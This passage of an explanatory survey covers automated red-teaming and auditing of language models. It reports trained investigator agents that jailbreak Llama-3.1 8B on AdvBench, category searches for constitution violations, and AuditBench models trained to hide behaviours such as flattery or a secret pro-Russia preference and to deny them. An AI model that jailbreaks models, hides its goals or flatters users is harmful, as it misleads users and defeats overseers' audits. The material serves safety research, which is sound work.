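In the main experiment, they looked for false statements by GPT-3. They had expected to label statements as true or false by common knowledge, but many sampled statements, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", were neither, so they added a third label. Contractors labelled 20,000 statements, about 60% as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither.

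The third label made a difference. For comparison, Casper and colleagues ran the same search with a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims. It labeled 95% of the resulting outputs false, but most were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. The classifier's training data contained no such text, and it could only label text true or false. With the new classifier, the search produced text about American politics, including topics common in misinformation. The share that this classifier labeled false rose from 30% in the original sample to 74%.

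That 74% is weak evidence about GPT-3, because it comes from the same classifiers that guided the search. On statements held back from training, the classifiers recognised only 44% of the false ones and 19% of those that were neither true nor false. Many of the outputs were also broken fragments that anyone would struggle to call true or false. The comparison between the two classifiers is more convincing, since it shows that people who look at a model's outputs first can write a better definition of failure. But the researchers knew from the start that they wanted falsehoods, and they left it to later work to try the method without knowing what the failure would be.

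### Investigators that work from a description

The investigator agents of Li and colleagues are language models trained to write a prompt x for any target they receive. For string elicitation, where the target is an exact reply y, the training objective has three terms:

maximise E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ · (entropy of the prompts) + β₂ · E[log p(x)]

The first term is the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed, averaged over many targets. The second rewards the investigator for writing varied prompts for the same target. The third rewards fluency, measured by the probability p(x) that the model under investigation assigns to the prompt.

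Running a model forwards is easy, so the researchers first gave the model a large number of ordinary prompts and recorded its replies. They trained the investigator to recover each prompt from the reply. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each target, and the researchers trained it to prefer those that made the target more likely.

This second stage tended to settle on one trick, which was to ask the model to repeat the target. Li and colleagues therefore trained further investigators with a penalty on strategies already found:

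reward = log p(y | x) − λ · log p_earlier(x | y)

Here p_earlier is the probability that the previous investigators, taken together, would write the same prompt. In a toy example where the target string is "over the lazy dog", the earlier investigators might write "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" with probability 0.5 and "The quick brown fox jumps" with probability 0.001. If λ is 0.5, the second prompt gets the higher reward even if it is 20 times less likely to produce the string. In the experiments, later investigators learned to begin with a summary or list of topics that led naturally to the target.

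An investigator without the penalty for adding variety succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests against Llama-3.1 8B, with 25 prompts for each request. In a related set of results, the investigator without the penalty and the combined set of penalised investigators both succeeded on 98% of requests, but the combined set's prompts were more varied, with an entropy of 2.08 compared with 0.30. The judge was known to count some failures as successes.

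Some of the investigator's strategies probably came from people. The first stage of its training used real conversations with chatbots, which can include hand-written jailbreaks. When the researchers replaced the real conversations with synthetic ones, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1 8B but fell from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the investigator had not trained against.

For rubric elicitation, the researchers took descriptions of bad behaviour from two sources. They used 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red makes bulls angry. Another 3,804 rubrics described symptoms from the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric disorders. With 25 prompts per rubric, the investigators elicited 85% of the false beliefs and 81% of the "aberrant behaviors". Investigators with only the first stage of training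 reached 82% and 76%, so optimisation added little.

Some of these successes are also debatable. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a prompt in the voice of someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued the scenario. The paper presents the response as a hallucination, but many readers would call it fiction.

Training an investigator directly on the rubric score worked no better than the first stage alone. The rubric was a looser target, and it became useful only after Li and colleagues turned it back into target strings. They first trained a model to write replies that would satisfy the rubric, then searched for prompts that produced those replies.

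### Behaviours too rare to reward

Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to learn from, and an investigator may never see one if the behaviour is rare enough.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, worked on this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). According to the lab's description in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it trained investigator models to write realistic prompts that bring out specified behaviours in open-weight models. The reward was what Transluce calls the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A talk on the work, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that a separate "proposal" model supplies the replies, which gives the investigator a smoother reward.

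A standard inequality gives a bound of this kind. If p is the model under investigation, q the proposal model and r(y) the judge's score for a reply y, then:

log E_p[r(y)] ≥ E_q[log r(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The investigator wants to increase the left side. Estimating the right side requires sampling replies only from q, which the researchers can choose so that it produces bad replies as often as they like. Suppose q always writes one particular rude reply with a score of 1, and the cooking assistant would write it once in a million times. The right side is then log 0.000001, or −13.8. A prompt that makes the reply ten times as likely raises it to −11.5. The investigator can tell that the second prompt is better, although sampling from the assistant would almost certainly have produced no rude replies to either prompt.

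*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* tests this reward on harder behaviours, which never appeared in thousands of attempts on the original model but appeared readily in a version with weaker refusals. The investigator was itself a safety-trained model and often refused to write the prompts. Investigators trained on many behaviours learned to write them, while those trained on a single behaviour could keep refusing until the end of training.

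*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues at Transluce, 2026) has since reported over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models, each in response to a single message. The researchers used one search that evolves prompts with access to the model's internals and another that generates and tests prompts in bulk. Some behaviours are dangerous and others only odd. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian, and the researchers don't know why. Some behaviours appear in 1% of replies to a prompt and others in nearly all of them.

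For each behaviour, a judge model used a rubric of yes-or-no questions, and the searches often found responses that met the rubric without showing the behaviour. An early rubric for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts that the search had found, then had an AI agent revise the rubric until its results matched those labels. As in the GPT-3 experiment, people improved the definition of failure by looking at what the model had done.

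Some failures take more than one message to elicit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained a model to hold conversations with the target. In one task, the model tried to make the target withdraw a correct answer after the user wrongly challenged it. With a few thousand queries to the target, the method had average success rates of 45% on this task, 19% on a memory task and 77% on jailbreaking. Fixed tests from existing benchmarks found few failures or none. Models released within a year of one such benchmark had nearly perfect scores on it, but Huang and colleagues found that they still made the same kind of mistake in other conversations.

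### Searching for categories of ordinary questions

All these methods look for particular prompts or conversations. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that this makes them too narrow. An optimised prompt may work only with its exact wording, which no user is likely to type. Fixed tests, by contrast, contain too few questions to catch rare failures.

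Abstractive red-teaming searches for a category of question instead, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If many different questions in a category cause bad replies, a user who asks a new one will probably get a bad reply too. To score a category, the program writes 16 questions that belong to it, sends them to the model and averages the scores:

R(c) = (1/16) · Σᵢ r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

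Here r measures how badly the reply yᵢ to the question xᵢ breaks a given principle. The researchers trained a separate scoring model for each of 12 principles from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. They also trained one model to propose categories and another to write questions, using 1.4 million messages from public collections.

They then used two search algorithms:

- **Category-level reinforcement learning** trains the model that proposes categories to propose higher-scoring ones. It leaves the question writer alone, so the questions stay ordinary.
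- **Query-category iteration** keeps a small pool of the highest-scoring questions. A language model describes what they have in common, and the program writes new questions that share all or only some of those features, along with questions from random categories. The best questions go into the pool and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the cooking assistant is rude to people who ask in French for a numbered list of pancake toppings. Query-category iteration would also try French questions that don't ask for a list, and English questions that do. If only the French questions drew rude replies, they would come to make up most of the pool.

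Rahn and colleagues compared the two algorithms with random sampling of categories, allowing about 100,000 queries per run. In every comparison, both algorithms found categories with much higher scores than random sampling did. Reinforcement learning usually found slightly worse behaviour in the end, while query-category iteration found bad behaviour sooner.

Across seven models, the researchers found many categories of failure that surprised them. For example, when users asked Claude Sonnet 4 for an essay about the Spring Festival, it reminisced about a childhood in China, which breaks the principle that the assistant shouldn't claim a personal history. Whether that is a serious failure depends on whether the user expected a fictional narrator.

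Without further guidance, the searches often found questions that looked like attempted jailbreaks, so the researchers added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any question that openly asks for bad behaviour. Rahn and colleagues explain in a shorter account that language, format and topic can combine in unexpected ways. For example, questions about future technology were far more likely to produce predictions of AI rule when they were in Chinese and asked for a list.

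How often users will see the problem depends on how common the category is, as well as on its score. If one message in 100,000 belongs to a category and half of those get a bad reply, a service that handles ten million messages a day will give about 50 bad replies a day in that category. The forecasting methods described earlier estimate such risks but don't identify what the questions have in common, whereas a category gives a developer something specific to fix.

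### Looking for behaviours that someone has hidden

An auditor with no stated target must both decide what is suspicious and find it. Researchers can measure how well auditors do this by hiding a known behaviour in a model and checking whether the auditors find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

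The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
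| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that writes varied openings of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

When the agent could only chat with the model, it missed the behaviour in nearly two-thirds of runs, even though it knew there was something to find. Its average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been through the stronger training against confessing.

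Extra evidence sometimes made the agent perform worse. When given Petri's summaries, it asked the model fewer questions of its own. It noticed models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. It also had trouble identifying behavior that the summaries described directly. When one model became more and more cheerful during a conversation, agents took this for a tendency to please the user.

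An earlier project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), ran into a similar problem. Its agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of runs, partly because it stuck to its first ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

Real failures could be harder to find than these planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they taught each behaviour deliberately through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. They also didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had. An agent that found one of those would get no credit, because even this test of open-ended auditing scores agents only on a list of planted behaviours.

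### Many scenarios or a higher hit rate

With a limited budget, an auditor can test many situations briefly or work harder on a few. Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, tests many situations. A researcher describes a behaviour, and a language model invents varied scenarios in which that behaviour might occur, plays the user and scores the conversations. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, and designed and produced the tests in only a few days.

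Bloom doesn't use the results of one conversation to improve the next. A later extension, WILT, keeps Bloom's scenarios but adds two kinds of optimisation. In the first, which resembles PAIR, the auditor revises its strategy using the scores of earlier conversations. The second changes how the program samples the model's replies. At each step, it favours tokens that are likely both under the model's normal probabilities and under the probabilities the model would have if told to show the behaviour. It rules out any token that the model would normally be very unlikely to write.

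In tests on four small models and eight behaviours, WILT scored higher than Bloom in 30 of the 32 model-behaviour pairs. For one behaviour in Qwen3.5-4B, WILT averaged 100%, while Bloom averaged 51% when it used the same amount of computation to repeat each scenario and keep the best result. One of the eight behaviours was a harmless control, bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation. For example, Llama-3.2-3B compared the chemistry of browning food to the social life of a goblin tribe when asked why food browns as it cooks.

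WILT gives developers more examples to study, but it doesn't make the search broader. Both methods used the same 100 scenarios, and neither can test a situation that the auditor model doesn't generate. WILT's scores also don't measure how often the behaviour would occur in normal use. If a reply depends on five tokens that each have a 2% chance, the model will write all five about once in 300 million attempts, even if every other token is very likely.

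The choice of method can also change which model looks safest, as it did when WILT replaced Bloom. Anthropic warns of a related problem with searches designed to find interesting behaviour. The resulting scenarios often contain details that suit the models used during the search, so another model may have a lower failure rate only because nobody found the version that would affect it.

### Counting what the search missed

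A test with 100 listed requests has a known total, so a success rate of 40% means the attack failed on 60 of them. An open-ended search has no known total, so the 1,300 patterns in *WeirdChat* could be most of those six models' failures or a small part of them.

Even the number of failures found depends on how people group the results. The catalogue lists denying being an AI and claiming to have a physical body as separate failures. Someone else might count them as one, or split each into several by what triggers it.

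Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two independent catches, and the same calculation could be applied to failures. If one search finds 40 failures and another finds 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. But the estimate is right only if a failure found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two searches that use similar language models to write prompts and judge replies will tend to find and miss the same failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

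Planted behaviours avoid this problem because the researchers know how many there are. Researchers can use them to show that one auditor is better than another at finding behaviours of that kind, but not to show how many unplanted failures remain. A search that finds no failures can't show that either. Perez and colleagues treat a lack of failures as evidence of low risk only for questions like the ones they generated.
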